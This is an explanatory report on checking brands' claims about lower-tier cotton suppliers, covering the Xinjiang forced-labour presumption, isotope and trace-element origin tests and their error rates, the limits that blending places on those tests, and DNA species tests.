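# Forensic origin tests, factory lists and traceability platforms as checks on claims about lower-tier suppliers

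## Cotton supply tiers and the claims made about them

Origin tests, factory lists and traceability platforms are ways to check what clothing brands say about suppliers they do not deal with directly. A brand normally has contracts with the factories that sew its garments, but rarely with the mills that make the fabric and yarn, and even more rarely with the farms that grow the cotton. When a brand promises that a shirt contains no cotton from a particular region, it is making a claim about those farms.

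The clothing industry sorts suppliers into tiers by their distance from the brand. Tier 1 suppliers sew the garment, those in the tiers below make fabric and yarn, and those at the bottom gin and grow the cotton. A lower-tier claim is a statement about a supplier or material below tier 1. The brand usually gets this information from its sewing factory, which got it from someone else.

### From the field to the shirt

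Most Indian cotton farmers work a single plot of under five acres. Responsible Sourcing Network's *Shining a Light on the Missing Links of the Global Cotton Industry* describes a visit to four of the roughly 90 gins around Raichur, in south-central India. (A gin separates the fibre from the seed and presses it into bales.) Each gin bought from more than a thousand farmers. The ginners called the number of their suppliers "uncountable" and kept minimal records of them. They put every purchase in one large heap before processing it, and they did not ask how the farms treated their pickers.

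Four gins in one town are weak evidence about gins in general, and practice varies. The organic, Fairtrade and Better Cotton programmes keep track of the farms. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture uses a permanent identification for each bale from the gin to the mill, according to CottonWorks' *U.S. Cotton Traceability*. But for ordinary cotton from smallholders, the record of the individual farm can be lost at the gin, the first industrial step.

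Cotton in a bale is fairly secure against mixing until the spinning mill opens it. YESS (2018), a draft standard for spinning mills that came out of Responsible Sourcing Network's work, rates the risk in transit as low because it is difficult to mix cotton inside a pressed bale.

Mills deliberately blend cotton from many bales because the crop varies and they need uniform yarn. Delhom, Martin and Schreiner (2017) describe the process in *Textile Industry Needs*. Workers arrange 30 to more than 70 bales on the floor in a group called a laydown, and a machine moves across them, skimming a thin layer from the top of each. Other machines clean the tufts and card them into sliver, a soft rope of roughly parallel fibres. Another machine then draws six to eight slivers into one to even out the remaining variation. Mills often repeat this step before spinning the fibre into yarn, and two rounds combine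 36 to 64 slivers. Many mills choose the bales for a laydown with software that uses measurements such as strength, length, fineness and colour, but not country of origin. A short length of yarn can therefore contain fibre from dozens of bales and, through gins like those in Raichur, from thousands of farms.

A fabric mill then knits the yarn and dyes the cloth, a factory cuts and sews it, and the brand buys the shirt. The fabric mill relies on the spinner's statement of the cotton's origin, the sewing factory on the fabric mill's, and the brand on the sewing factory's. The sewing factory can unknowingly pass on a false statement, because the dyed cloth gives no sign of the error.

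Murphy (2021), in *Laundering Cotton*, a study of how cotton from China's Xinjiang region reaches foreign shops, found that brands may not know which Chinese manufacturers their suppliers buy from. In the chain the study describes, Chinese mills sell yarn and fabric to manufacturers in countries such as Bangladesh and Indonesia, and those manufacturers sell finished clothes to the brands. Murphy considers self-assessment questionnaires from first- and second-tier suppliers insufficient on their own.

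Spinning mills are where raw cotton enters the textile industry, as Responsible Sourcing Network's *Introducing the Spinner Verification Initiative* notes, so the spinner is the last firm in the chain that handles cotton in bales with an origin attached. The network's earlier announcement, *RSN Releases To The Spinner Report*, urged brands to go from "not knowingly sourcing" cotton picked by forced labour to "knowing and not sourcing" it. A brand can truthfully make the first claim without knowing anything about where its cotton came from.

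A certificate does not necessarily show where a product's cotton came from. Under mass balance, an accounting rule, a firm must match the volume of certified cotton it sells to the volume it buys, but it may mix certified cotton with any other. The Better Cotton Initiative's *Better Cotton Chain of Custody Guidelines* (2020) set the rules for the world's largest cotton sustainability programme. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that the programme then traced its cotton from farm to gin and was looking for ways to trace it further. The obstacle was commercial, because keeping the cotton physically separate makes trading less flexible and leaves mills less room to blend.

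### Origin, handling and working conditions

Lower-tier claims tend to conflate three questions: where the cotton grew, which firms handled it, and under what conditions people worked. Answering one may not answer the others. Murphy cites reports that Chinese authorities have moved workers from Xinjiang to factories thousands of miles away in the interior of the country, so cotton from Texas could in principle be processed by people working under coercion. Conversely, zenith's *The business with bloody cotton* (2022), an investigation with the German broadcaster NDR that is otherwise highly critical of the industry, accepts that not all Xinjiang cotton involves forced labour.

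Isotope and trace-element tests indicate only where the cotton was grown. They compare the fibre's chemistry, which varies by growing region, with samples of known origin. Tests of the plant's native DNA identify only its species or variety. When customs officers send a garment to a laboratory, the results also indicate only where the cotton was grown, but they have legal consequences.

An added DNA marker, a manufactured sequence that a firm sprays on the fibre, is a check on handling. Finding it in a shirt shows that some tagged fibre got there, but not what other cotton was blended with it. Published factory lists and shipping records are also checks on handling. A list identifies a site and a shipping record connects two firms, but neither shows which bales went into a particular shirt.

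Traceability platforms are harder to match to one type of claim. Cotton Incorporated (2025) defines them as digital systems that track movement and handling through the supply chain, but they can also store statements about origin and labour. They hold whatever firms enter. Sheffield Hallam University, where Murphy's study originated, relays reports from auditors who found fraudulent data in corporate tracking platforms, mislabelled products and suppliers who refused to give information.

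No laboratory test measures working conditions. Somebody has to visit the site or talk to its workers, and the findings cover only that site at that time. Even a thorough audit of a sewing factory in Dhaka is no evidence about conditions where the cotton was picked.

### Why Xinjiang became the test case

Xinjiang grew 6.17 million of the 6.64 million tonnes of cotton China produced in 2025, or 93 per cent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on the National Cotton Output in 2025* (2025). *The World and United States Cotton Outlook* (Lanclos, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2025/26 world crop at 119.9 million bales of 480 pounds, about 26 million tonnes, which gives Xinjiang roughly 24 per cent of the world's cotton. The share would be nearer 27 per cent on the American estimate of the Chinese crop, which is higher than China's own. A buyer of unspecified Chinese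 cotton is almost certainly buying Xinjiang cotton, and a mill anywhere that blends Chinese yarn or fibre into its goods is likely to be using some.

Murphy cites estimates that the Chinese government has held as many as 1.8 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other minorities in internment camps, and describes state programmes that "transfer" people into farm and factory work under threat of detention. The study draws on 525 testimonies from victims and their families, as well as Chinese state media and company disclosures. China rejects these allegations. *Shein's Cotton Tied to Chinese Region Accused of Forced Labor* (Prasso, 2022) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called the allegation "a huge lie made up by anti-China forces", and reports the government's position that Xinjiang has only job-creation programmes.

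Chinese media also say that machines now do most of the harvesting, and one state television report put their share at more than 85 per cent of field work. Journalists at zenith checked this with satellite images, because a machine turns a white field brown faster than pickers do. They concluded that in 2021 cotton was picked by hand on just over 900,000 of 2.7 million hectares, and that hand-picking accounted for about 96 per cent of the cotton around the southern city of Kashgar. These findings undercut the official figure, but they do not show that any given picker worked under duress. Mechanised harvesting would also not refute the allegations about factories.

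The United States responded to the allegations with a ban on Xinjiang cotton, which took effect in January 2021, and then with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which became law on December 23, 2021. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security (2022) said the Act was meant to strengthen the existing prohibition on importing goods made with forced labour. Since June 2022, US authorities have applied a rebuttable presumption that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour, which leaves the importer to prove otherwise. Squire Patton Boggs' *Is Your Organization Complying With the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act?* (2022) quotes wording that extends the presumption to goods made "wholly or in part" in the region. Under that wording, one Xinjiang bale in a laydown of fifty, or two per cent of the fibre, would be enough to bring the yarn under the presumption.

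Covington's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Strategy and Guidance Released* (2022) describes two ways an importer can respond to the presumption of forced labour. It can show that its supply chain has no connection to Xinjiang or to a firm on the government's list, or it can admit the connection and overcome the presumption. According to Steptoe's *Understanding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act and What Comes Next*, overcoming the presumption requires the importer to have followed the official guidance, answered every customs inquiry in full, and provided "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods were not made with forced labour.

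Origin tests carry so much weight in this dispute about labour because cotton from the region is presumed to be produced with forced labour. The tests themselves cannot detect coercion. Responsible Sourcing Network had reasoned similarly about Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan when their governments organised the harvest by force. It argued that if all the cotton from a country is tainted, there is no need to trace it to the farm. This inference is only as good as the generalisation about the region, which is why China disputes the generalisation and not the laboratory results.

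In principle an importer could rebut the presumption with an audit, but an audit depends on workers who can answer freely, and Murphy concludes that in Xinjiang such methods are "simply impossible". An auditor with decades of experience told zenith anonymously that the government must approve each forced-labour audit separately and often declines, and that intelligence officers visit the auditors' Chinese employees at home. At one site, he said, the "workers" the factory produced did not know the job, apparently because the factory was hiding who really did the sewing. At another, the factory's owner also owned the local prison. He is one unnamed source, but the US government, in Covington's account of its strategy, also acknowledges how hard credible audits are there. One would expect a clean report from a Xinjiang factory whether or not the workers were there by choice, so such a report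 is very weak evidence that they were.

### How often a test is right

Diagnostic testing has a vocabulary for this weakness. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and an audit of the kind just described has very little of it. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of true cases in the whole group under test. Suppose that 20 of 100 garments contain Xinjiang cotton, and that a laboratory test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent each. (These figures are for illustration and describe no actual laboratory.)

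| | Contains Xinjiang cotton | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the garment | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Test clears the garment | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 26 flagged garments, 18 contain Xinjiang cotton, so a flag is right 69 per cent of the time, not 90. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). If only 10 of the 100 garments contained Xinjiang cotton, the same test would flag 9 of them and 9 of the other 90, so a flag would be right only half the time.

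The table also shows that the share of garments a test flags, here 26 per cent, can differ from the prevalence. The same applies to survey results: in a study covered by The Business of Fashion, 19 per cent of 822 products tested positive, but that need not be the prevalence. Origin tests can produce false flags because laboratories typically report that a sample is consistent with a region, meaning that it falls within the range measured there, which does not rule out every other origin.

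### The same question about AI agents

Some AI systems now delegate work in a way that raises a similar problem. An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents, which may in turn hand parts of their work to further subagents. The user may see only the orchestrator's final report, which might state that one subagent searched the literature and another checked the calculations. That user is in much the same position as a brand that has only a declaration from its sewing factory. Which model produced the work, which agents handled it, and what instructions and permissions they had are again separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

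## Laboratory studies of isotope and trace-element tests

An isotope test analyses the cotton itself, so it needs no records from the firms between the farm and the shop. The fibre can indicate origin because a plant builds it from what its roots and leaves take in. The measurements are very precise. Most of the doubt about a result comes from comparing it with samples of known origin and from the mixing of cotton at the spinning mill.

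### Why cotton differs from place to place

Isotopes are atoms of an element that have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons, so some are heavier than others. About 98.9 per cent of carbon atoms have six neutrons (carbon-12) and 1.1 per cent have seven (carbon-13). Both behave as carbon, but molecules that contain the heavier isotope generally evaporate, diffuse or react slightly more slowly, so natural processes shift the ratio between the two, an effect called fractionation.

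Hydrogen and oxygen ratios vary with place mainly because of rain. As clouds move inland from the sea, water molecules with heavy hydrogen or heavy oxygen tend to fall first, so rain farther inland contains fewer of them. Chen and Bontempo (2025), in *Application of Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry (IRMS) in the Geographical Determination of Selected Herbs*, report that plants from coastal, hot or dry places generally have higher ratios than plants from cool, wet or inland ones. Meier-Augenstein, Daeid and Kemp (2012) explain in *Investigating the Origin of Cotton in Yarn Using Multivariate Isotope Profiles* that cotton gets all its hydrogen from the water its roots take up. The hydrogen ratio of cellulose, which makes up nearly all of the fibre, stays fairly close to that of the water.

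Irrigation complicates this because the lighter water molecules in an open channel evaporate first in hot weather, so the water that reaches the field is heavier than the rain or river water it came from. Cotton from two farms with the same rainfall can therefore have different ratios, as can cotton grown on one farm in a cool year and a hot year.

Carbon isotope ratios vary less. Cotton takes its carbon from carbon dioxide in the air, which has much the same isotope ratio everywhere. The differences arise mainly in the leaf, where temperature and drought affect the proportion of the lighter isotope that the plant incorporates. Nitrogen isotope ratios are a poor guide to place because they depend heavily on the fertiliser the farmer uses, and because cotton fibre contains very little nitrogen.

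Trace metals come largely from the soil. Because soil and rainfall can vary differently from place to place, these metals can separate regions that hydrogen and oxygen isotopes do not. Ziegler, Costa and colleagues found in *Tracing the origin of cotton*, a study by WWF Germany and a Scottish university laboratory, that manganese helped to characterise Chinese cotton, and strontium Turkish and Uzbek cotton.

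### From fibre to delta value

The natural differences are tiny. The share of carbon-13 varies by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so laboratories state each ratio as a deviation from an international standard, in parts per thousand. This is the delta value:

δ = (*R*(sample) / *R*(standard) − 1) × 1,000

*R* is the ratio of the heavy isotope to the light one. The standard for hydrogen and oxygen represents average ocean water, and the carbon standard is based on a fossil. Each standard is the zero point of its delta scale. Cotton with a carbon value of −24 has a ratio 2.4 per cent below the standard, and cotton with an oxygen value of 30 has a ratio 3 per cent above that of ocean water.

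The laboratory first cleans the fibre, which includes removing any polyester, elastane or nylon, because synthetics distort the reading. In a patent application from New Zealand, Frew (2022) describes a solvent for each: phenol in dichloromethane for polyester, ethanol in dimethylformamide for elastane, and hydrochloric acid for nylon. Frew says most known ways of separating blends alter the isotope ratios of the natural fibre. In the application's own examples, the cotton's carbon, oxygen and hydrogen values stayed within measurement error of the original.

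Humidity also complicates hydrogen measurements, because a few per cent of the hydrogen in cotton is loosely bound and swaps places with hydrogen from moisture in the air. Meier-Augenstein's group measured 2.7 per cent in one study and 4.6 per cent in a later one. If the higher figure is right, the same cotton would read 4.6 parts per thousand lower in a laboratory whose water vapour was 100 parts per thousand lighter than another's. To limit this effect, laboratories leave all samples in the same atmosphere for days before analysis, and some also correct for the exchange mathematically. Eckmann and Beussman (2026), in *Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry*, did not make that correction and warn readers not to compare their hydrogen values with those of other studies.

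A technician then weighs a fraction of a milligram of fibre into a metal capsule, tin for carbon and silver for hydrogen and oxygen. One furnace, at about 1,000°C, burns the fibre to carbon dioxide. Another, at more than 1,400°C and without an oxygen supply, breaks it down into hydrogen gas and carbon monoxide. The gases pass into an isotope ratio mass spectrometer, where a magnet deflects the charged molecules. It deflects heavier molecules less, so they reach a different detector, and the instrument compares the signals. The laboratory runs reference materials of known composition alongside the samples to calibrate the results. For trace metals, it dissolves another portion of the fibre in hot acid and measures the metals' concentrations with a separate instrument.

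Meier-Augenstein and colleagues put the instrument's error at about 1 part per thousand for hydrogen and 0.15 for oxygen. The batches of cotton they tested differed by up to 55 parts per thousand for hydrogen and more than 4 for oxygen, so the instrument can easily detect differences of that size.

In the last step, the laboratory compares the test sample with its reference library, a collection of samples of known origin. The statistical methods vary. Cluster analysis groups samples with similar values without using their known origins, while discriminant analysis uses those origins to draw boundaries between regions. A nearest-neighbour rule assigns the test sample to the most common country among the library samples closest to it. Frew describes running about eight models on the same data.

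### What "consistent with" means

A laboratory usually reports whether cotton is consistent with the origin its supplier claims, meaning that its values fall within the library's range for that place. Fera Science defines verification the same way in its review of origin tests for food and animal feed, which two British government bodies commissioned. It adds that methods for identifying where a sample of unknown origin came from are unavailable or extremely limited.

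A match is weaker evidence of origin when more places would also match. In the study by Meier-Augenstein and colleagues, the Turkish cotton averaged −25 for hydrogen and 29.4 for oxygen, and the Argentine cotton about −24 and 29. If a supplier had sold the Argentine cotton as Turkish, a test of those two elements would probably have supported the false label.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of Turkish cotton falls within the library's Turkish range, and that 60 per cent of Argentine cotton does too. A match then multiplies the odds that the cotton is Turkish rather than Argentine by only about 1.6 (95/60). If just 5 per cent of Argentine cotton fell within the range, the factor would be 19, but the laboratory could word its report the same way.

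A mismatch is often more informative than a match. The archaeological study *Strontium isotope evidence for a trade network between southeastern Arabia and India* examined charred cotton from a second- or third-century building at Mleiha, in what is now the United Arab Emirates. The strontium ratios indicated that the cotton had not grown on the Oman Peninsula. They were compatible with an origin on the north-western coast of India but did not rule out other sources.

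A laboratory can reject a true claim if its reference library has too few samples. The three Egyptian batches that Meier-Augenstein and colleagues tested had hydrogen values of −8.2, 11.8 and 15.2. These values span about 23, while the Turkish and Uzbek cotton differed by only 14.5. If a library had held only the first Egyptian batch, the other two would have looked foreign. The researchers think those two probably grew in hotter conditions, with more evaporation from the irrigation channels.

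A laboratory can say that cotton is consistent with Xinjiang only after comparing it with samples from Xinjiang. Finding that it is inconsistent with Texas is not enough, because the cotton could come from somewhere else.

### Accuracy on raw cotton and undyed yarn

Published studies of cotton with a known origin are few and small. The pilot study just described tested six batches of undyed yarn from four countries. Both of its statistical methods distinguished the Uzbek yarn from the others, but cluster analysis grouped the Turkish yarn with the Argentine, and carbon was not useful. The researchers concluded that forensic use would need many more samples.

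US trade policy was one reason for further research. Schenk (2012), in the dissertation *Geographic Provenancing of Unprocessed Cotton Using Elemental Analysis and Stable Isotope Ratios*, noted that US ports relied on paper documents to identify where cotton came from. In 2014, Meier-Augenstein, Kemp, Schenk and Almirall published a study comparing 17 raw cotton samples from the United States with 15 from elsewhere. Cluster analysis put 15 of the 17 US samples in one group.

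If membership of that group counts as a positive result, the sensitivity was 88 per cent (15 out of 17). With so few samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 66 to 97 per cent. The specificity cannot be calculated from this result, because it depends on how many of the 15 foreign samples were in the same group. The analysis also did not test prediction, because it used all 32 samples to form the groups. A customs laboratory has to place a new sample, perhaps from a harvest that its library does not cover.

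Ziegler and colleagues came closer to that situation. They obtained 55 samples of raw cotton from 11 countries through the Bremen Cotton Exchange and measured hydrogen and carbon isotopes and 11 metals. They randomly divided samples into a library of 40 and a set of ten treated as unknowns, and repeated this ten times. They then used a nearest-neighbour rule to assign each unknown to a country from its hydrogen, carbon, strontium, manganese and zinc measurements. On average, 72 per cent of the assignments were correct.

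| Country | Correctly assigned | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 100% | 12% |
| Israel | 77% | 13% |
| India | 75% | 31% |
| China | 66% | 12% |
| United States | 61% | 23% |
| Turkey | 44% | 9% |

The model did far better than guesswork for every country in the table, so the fibre clearly carries information about where it grew. The individual percentages are less certain. The chances of a correct guess add up to 100 per cent across six countries, and each split used 50 samples rather than 55, so the other five countries were apparently left out. If those chances reflect the number of samples, China contributed about six and Turkey four or five, and one unusual bale could change either country's result considerably.

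The researchers also picked the five measurements because that combination performed best on these same samples. Choosing measurements this way tends to overstate a model's accuracy, which would probably be lower on new cotton samples. They did not know exactly where the cotton was grown either, so near-identical samples from one district may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

The 66 per cent figure means that the model missed about one Chinese sample in three. The study does not report specificity, so a seller whose American cotton fails such a test cannot tell how often the model mistakes other cotton for Chinese. A simple nearest-neighbour rule would also assign cotton from a country missing from the library to whichever listed country's cotton it most resembled.

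The model classified cotton by country, not province, but that matters little for China because nearly all Chinese cotton comes from Xinjiang. Distinguishing Xinjiang cotton from that of neighbouring countries is a greater worry. Chen and Bontempo caution that isotope ratios from places with similar conditions can overlap, and Xinjiang and Uzbekistan are both dry, inland regions that irrigate their cotton. Manganese may distinguish cotton from the two regions, and the model's perfect score for Uzbekistan is encouraging, though that score rests on about six samples.

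Tohi (2020) conducted a wider survey of raw cotton from 22 countries for a master's thesis at the University of Otago, *Exploration of the Techniques and Applications of δ2H, δ18O and δ13C Stable Isotope Analysis*. The thesis reports significant differences between countries, but the averages of two countries can differ significantly even when many individual samples overlap.

### Finished garments, thread and dye

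Brands and customs officers mostly need to test clothes, which have been through many hot baths and chemical treatments. Eckmann and Beussman tested finished goods, though their aim was to match fibres from a crime scene to a suspect's clothing. They compared eight items: three undershirts, two towels, two gauze pads and a length of bleached cloth. They measured 12 pieces of each over three days, and every pair of items differed significantly in carbon, oxygen or hydrogen isotope values. Average oxygen values ranged from 22 to 33.8 and hydrogen values from −65 to −12, but three undershirts from a single package were indistinguishable.

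So finished cotton from different sources can still be chemically distinct. Establishing where the cotton grew was outside the study's scope, and is harder than telling two shirts apart. Two cottons from the same country can differ, as the Egyptian batches did.

Eckmann and Beussman also found large differences within a shirt. The cloth of one undershirt had an oxygen value of 30.3 and its sewing thread 11.3, a wider gap than between any two of the eight items. The thread was not necessarily cotton from another region, because manufacturers often make sewing thread wholly or partly from synthetic fibre for strength. A laboratory that mixed thread into its sample would still get a misleading reading. In another undershirt, the back panel differed in carbon from the front and the sleeves, possibly because the factory had cut the parts from different bolts. The result from one swatch may therefore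 not apply to the cotton in the rest of the garment.

A library of raw cotton is a good guide to finished shirts only if dyeing, bleaching and other processing leave the delta values roughly unchanged. Eckmann and Beussman call for further work on the effect of dyes and other treatments. They cite a 2026 review by Jin, Shi and Wang, *Progress in Stable Isotope Analysis for Natural Fiber Traceability*, as covering fractionation in fibres due to environmental conditions, biological source and industrial processing.

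To answer this question, a German project that began in April 2021 had a year and about €105,000 to test cotton from known regions before and after bleaching, scouring, dyeing and finishing, according to Hochschule Niederrhein's *Textil-Tracker*. The partners were the university's textile institute, WWF Germany and Agroisolab, an isotope laboratory. Hochschule Niederrhein's *Background Textile-Tracker* reports the outcome in one sentence: chemical profiling throughout the textile chain "can be very useful" for checking whether a sample comes from a specific region. It gives no delta values before and after treatment and no rate of correct assignments. The sentence matches, almost word for word, the conclusion that Ziegler and colleagues drew about raw cotton.

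DBU, the German environmental foundation that funded the project, goes further and says the method is now established as a practical proof of origin for cotton textiles. Outsiders cannot judge how well supported that claim is without the figures, and Agroisolab has a commercial interest in the result because it sells isotope analysis.

Tohi similarly concluded that cotton "could be traced back to its origin" after processing. But all the processed samples came from the United States, so the thesis is better evidence that American cotton stays recognisable than that processed cotton from different countries can still be told apart.

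In *Dyeing Behavior of Blended Yarns Based on Stable Isotope Technology*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that oxygen values varied over a range of 1 part per thousand when they treated blended yarns with reactive dyes. That much variation would hardly matter when distinguishing Egyptian cotton, at about 33, from Uzbek cotton, at about 29, but it is more than the whole difference in oxygen between the Turkish and Argentine yarns. Taken together, the studies make it plausible that the signature survives ordinary processing in a recognisable form, but they do not show how many more errors a laboratory makes on a dyed shirt than on a raw bale.

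### Blended cotton

The studies of raw cotton treated each sample as the product of one country. Frew's application claims only that the standard procedure works well for "raw or single-origin samples", and Fera Science lists mixed origins as a problem for verifying food. Yet spinning mills routinely blend dozens of bales, which need not come from the same region.

The difficulty is that a mass spectrometer measures an average. If a fraction *f* of the fibre comes from region A and the rest from region B, the delta value of the yarn is

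δ(blend) = *f* × δ(A) + (1 − *f*) × δ(B)

The formula assumes that both cottons contain the same proportion of the element. This is nearly true for hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, because both are almost pure cellulose. The figures below are invented. They describe two materials, a yarn made of equal parts of cotton from A and B, and unblended cotton from a third region, C.

| Cotton | Hydrogen | Oxygen | Manganese (mg/kg) |
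|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | −60 | 24 | 4 |
| Region B | −20 | 32 | 8 |
| Equal blend of A and B | −40 | 28 | 6 |
| Region C | −40 | 28 | 15 |

The blend and the cotton from C have the same hydrogen and oxygen isotope ratios, so even a more precise instrument or a better statistical method could not distinguish them using those two elements alone. If the supplier claimed that the yarn came from C, the laboratory would find it consistent with C, although it contained no fibre from there. If A were Xinjiang, the test would have supported a false claim about yarn that was half Xinjiang cotton.

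Measuring manganese resolves the ambiguity in this example because the blend contains 6 milligrams per kilogram and cotton from C contains 15. If C's cotton also contained 6, the measurement would not help distinguish it from the blend. When each measurement is plotted on its own axis, all possible blends of A and B lie on a straight line between the two. Measuring another element helps when it places C farther from that line than measurement error and the natural spread of cotton within each region could explain.

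Measuring oxygen as well as hydrogen often adds limited information, because both largely depend on the plant's water. The Egyptian batches with the highest hydrogen values also had the highest oxygen values. Soil metals vary more independently, so they are worth including. But dyes, process water and machinery can also leave metals on the fibre, and Ziegler and colleagues measured metals only in raw cotton.

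Shares are harder to calculate when there are several sources. With *n* independent measurements and exact values for every source, a laboratory can calculate the shares of at most *n* + 1 sources, because it has one mixing equation for each measurement plus the condition that the shares add up to one. Hydrogen and oxygen could therefore separate at most three regions, and in the example they cannot separate A, B and C because the three lie on one line. The five measurements that Ziegler and colleagues used could in theory separate six. In practice the limit is lower because each region has a range of values, and the laboratory would also need to know which regions to consider.

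Small admixtures can be undetectable. Suppose one bale in a laydown of fifty came from Xinjiang, which is enough to trigger the US presumption. Even if its hydrogen isotope value differed from that of the other 49 by 40 parts per thousand, a very large difference, it would shift the yarn's value by only 0.8. That is less than the instrument's error of about 1, and far less than the spread among the three Egyptian batches. If Xinjiang cotton made up a tenth of the yarn, the shift would still be only 4. Testing smaller pieces would not solve the problem, because the smallest sample that gave Eckmann and Beussman stable results, 0.05 milligrams or about a millimetre of thread, still contains many fibres.

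A clean isotope result is therefore much better evidence that a shirt is not mostly Xinjiang cotton than that it contains none.

### Private libraries and the lack of blind trials

Commercial laboratories may well do better than the published studies because they can collect more samples, add new harvests every year and measure more elements. Eurofins' *How Isotopic Testing Verifies the Origin of Cotton* (2026) describes a commercial test that needs about ten grams of fibre and takes around 15 working days. The company compares the sample with a library that it says covers all major cotton-growing countries and is continually updated. It reports the result as consistent with the claimed origin, inconsistent with it or inconclusive, and gives a "quantitative confidence level".

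Eurofins acknowledges that the test evaluates a stated claim and does not discover an unknown origin. It also says that isotope signatures generally remain detectable after dyeing, whereas some processing stages may affect DNA. It calls the testing accurate but does not publish its sensitivity, its specificity or the number of reference samples from each region. A confidence level on an individual report is no substitute for these figures, because the laboratory calculates it from the same reference library. If the library lacks cotton from a hot year, or from a neighbouring region with similar signatures, the laboratory can report a wrong result with high confidence.

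The company also cites its accreditation under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation is a reason to trust that the staff and instruments measure delta values properly, but it does not by itself establish that the library is adequate. If the library is inadequate, a laboratory can measure a shirt accurately and still assign it to the wrong country.

Fera Science found these concerns in the food industry when it interviewed companies and enforcement bodies. Many reference databases are open only to the firms that sell the tests, and customers said they could not always judge how good or how current the data were. Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep their databases private, since a good one is expensive to build and is most of what they have to sell. Fera also found that few origin methods are accredited, and that a lack of proficiency tests,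 in which several laboratories analyse the same material, was undermining trust in the results.

No blind or inter-laboratory trial of cotton origin tests appears to have been published. Meier-Augenstein, Ziegler and their colleagues each tested their own method on their own samples. Such trials are feasible. Fera describes isotope and trace-element databases for Parmigiano Reggiano and Grana Padano cheese that have passed inter-laboratory validation. But those cheeses come from a defined part of Italy, so their origin is much easier to test than that of cotton from around the world.

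In an interlaboratory test for cotton, the organiser would have to send coded samples to several laboratories and withhold their origins until every laboratory had answered. The samples would need to include raw fibre, dyed cloth, blends in known proportions, and cotton from regions that some reference libraries do not cover. Each laboratory should report its delta values as well as its conclusion about origin. If two laboratories agreed on every measurement but named different countries, the organiser would know to look for the fault in their reference libraries.

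## DNA tests and added DNA markers

A hot summer can change cotton's isotope ratios but not its DNA, so a DNA laboratory does not need reference samples from every region and harvest. But cotton's DNA does not record where the plant grew.

Press reports often use "DNA testing" both for native DNA tests, which identify the cotton's species, and for tests for an added marker, which firms usually spray on the fibre at the gin.

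The findings of Xinjiang cotton in clothes on sale, including those from the study of 822 products, come from measuring isotope ratios, not from DNA tests or added DNA markers. Tests of native DNA could not have produced them, because upland cotton from Xinjiang and Texas is the same species.

### What native DNA can identify

Most of the world's cotton is upland, *Gossypium hirsutum*. A second species, *Gossypium barbadense*, has longer fibres that make finer and more durable cloth. The trade calls it extra-long-staple cotton and sells it under names such as Pima and Giza. *Welspun scandal follows years of plummeting Egyptian cotton output* (Cohen, 2016) reports that long and extra-long staple made up 2.5 per cent of world production, and that American Pima cost more than twice as much as ordinary cotton. A mill can therefore save a lot of money by replacing some of the Pima in its yarn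 with upland.

A species test can detect that substitution. Applied DNA Sciences, an American company that sells one under the name fiberTyping, acknowledged in an advertorial that the test did not identify the country of origin. It listed American, Egyptian, Australian, Chinese, Peruvian, Brazilian and Indian cottons that all carry *barbadense* DNA. Finding upland cotton in a sheet labelled as extra-long-staple Egyptian disproves the label, but finding only *barbadense* does not confirm it. The cotton could be Chinese, and since nearly all Chinese cotton comes from Xinjiang, a sheet could pass a native DNA test and still fall under the US presumption of forced labour.

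Applied DNA Sciences worked with the US Department of Agriculture on distinguishing cotton varieties such as Giza 86 and Giza 88. Just Style reported in 2019 that the company was about to begin validating tests for Egyptian Pima. A reliable variety test would rule out more false labels, but it would not show where the cotton was grown, because a farmer in another country can plant the same seed.

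### Extraction, amplification and damage

To extract DNA, a laboratory typically grinds the sample and warms it in a solution of CTAB, a detergent that breaks open cells and helps separate DNA from other plant material. A technician then adds alcohol to make the DNA clump together, collects it and dissolves it in water.

The amount is usually too small to analyse directly, so the laboratory multiplies a chosen stretch of it by the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The technician adds an enzyme that copies DNA, the building blocks for new strands, and primers, which are short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the stretch. A machine then repeats three steps:

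1. It heats the mixture to about 95°C, which separates the two strands of each DNA molecule.
2. It cools the mixture to somewhere around 55 or 60°C, so that the primers attach to the strands.
3. It warms the mixture to about 72°C, and the enzyme builds a new strand from each primer.

Each PCR cycle can at most double the number of copies, so *n* cycles turn *N* copies into at most *N* × 2ⁿ. Ten copies can become about ten billion after 30 cycles. To tell species apart, the laboratory copies a stretch of DNA that differs between them. In quantitative PCR (qPCR), a fluorescent dye brightens as copies accumulate, and the instrument records the cycle at which the light crosses a set threshold. The more DNA there was at the start, the earlier the light crosses it.

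Cotton fibre is a poor source of DNA. Each fibre is a single cell that dies before harvest, and Applied DNA Sciences says its nuclear DNA has almost completely broken down by about 45 days after flowering. The company says the ordinary CTAB method of extracting DNA worked only on raw, unwashed cotton with bits of seed in it. Its own test uses DNA from chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. It says it found in 2009 that this DNA survives in mature fibre. The company made this argument while attacking a rival test from Egypt's Cotton Research Institute, so it had a commercial reason to stress the weakness of nuclear DNA.

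Bleaching and finishing make the problem worse because hot alkali, peroxide and repeated rinsing can wash DNA out of the cloth or break it. PCR can copy a stretch of DNA only if it is unbroken from one primer to the other. If processing has broken a strand at random in one per cent of its positions, a stretch of 100 positions has a 37 per cent chance of being intact (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a stretch of 500 has a 0.7 per cent chance. Laboratories that test finished cloth therefore do better with short stretches. If no DNA amplifies, the result is inconclusive.

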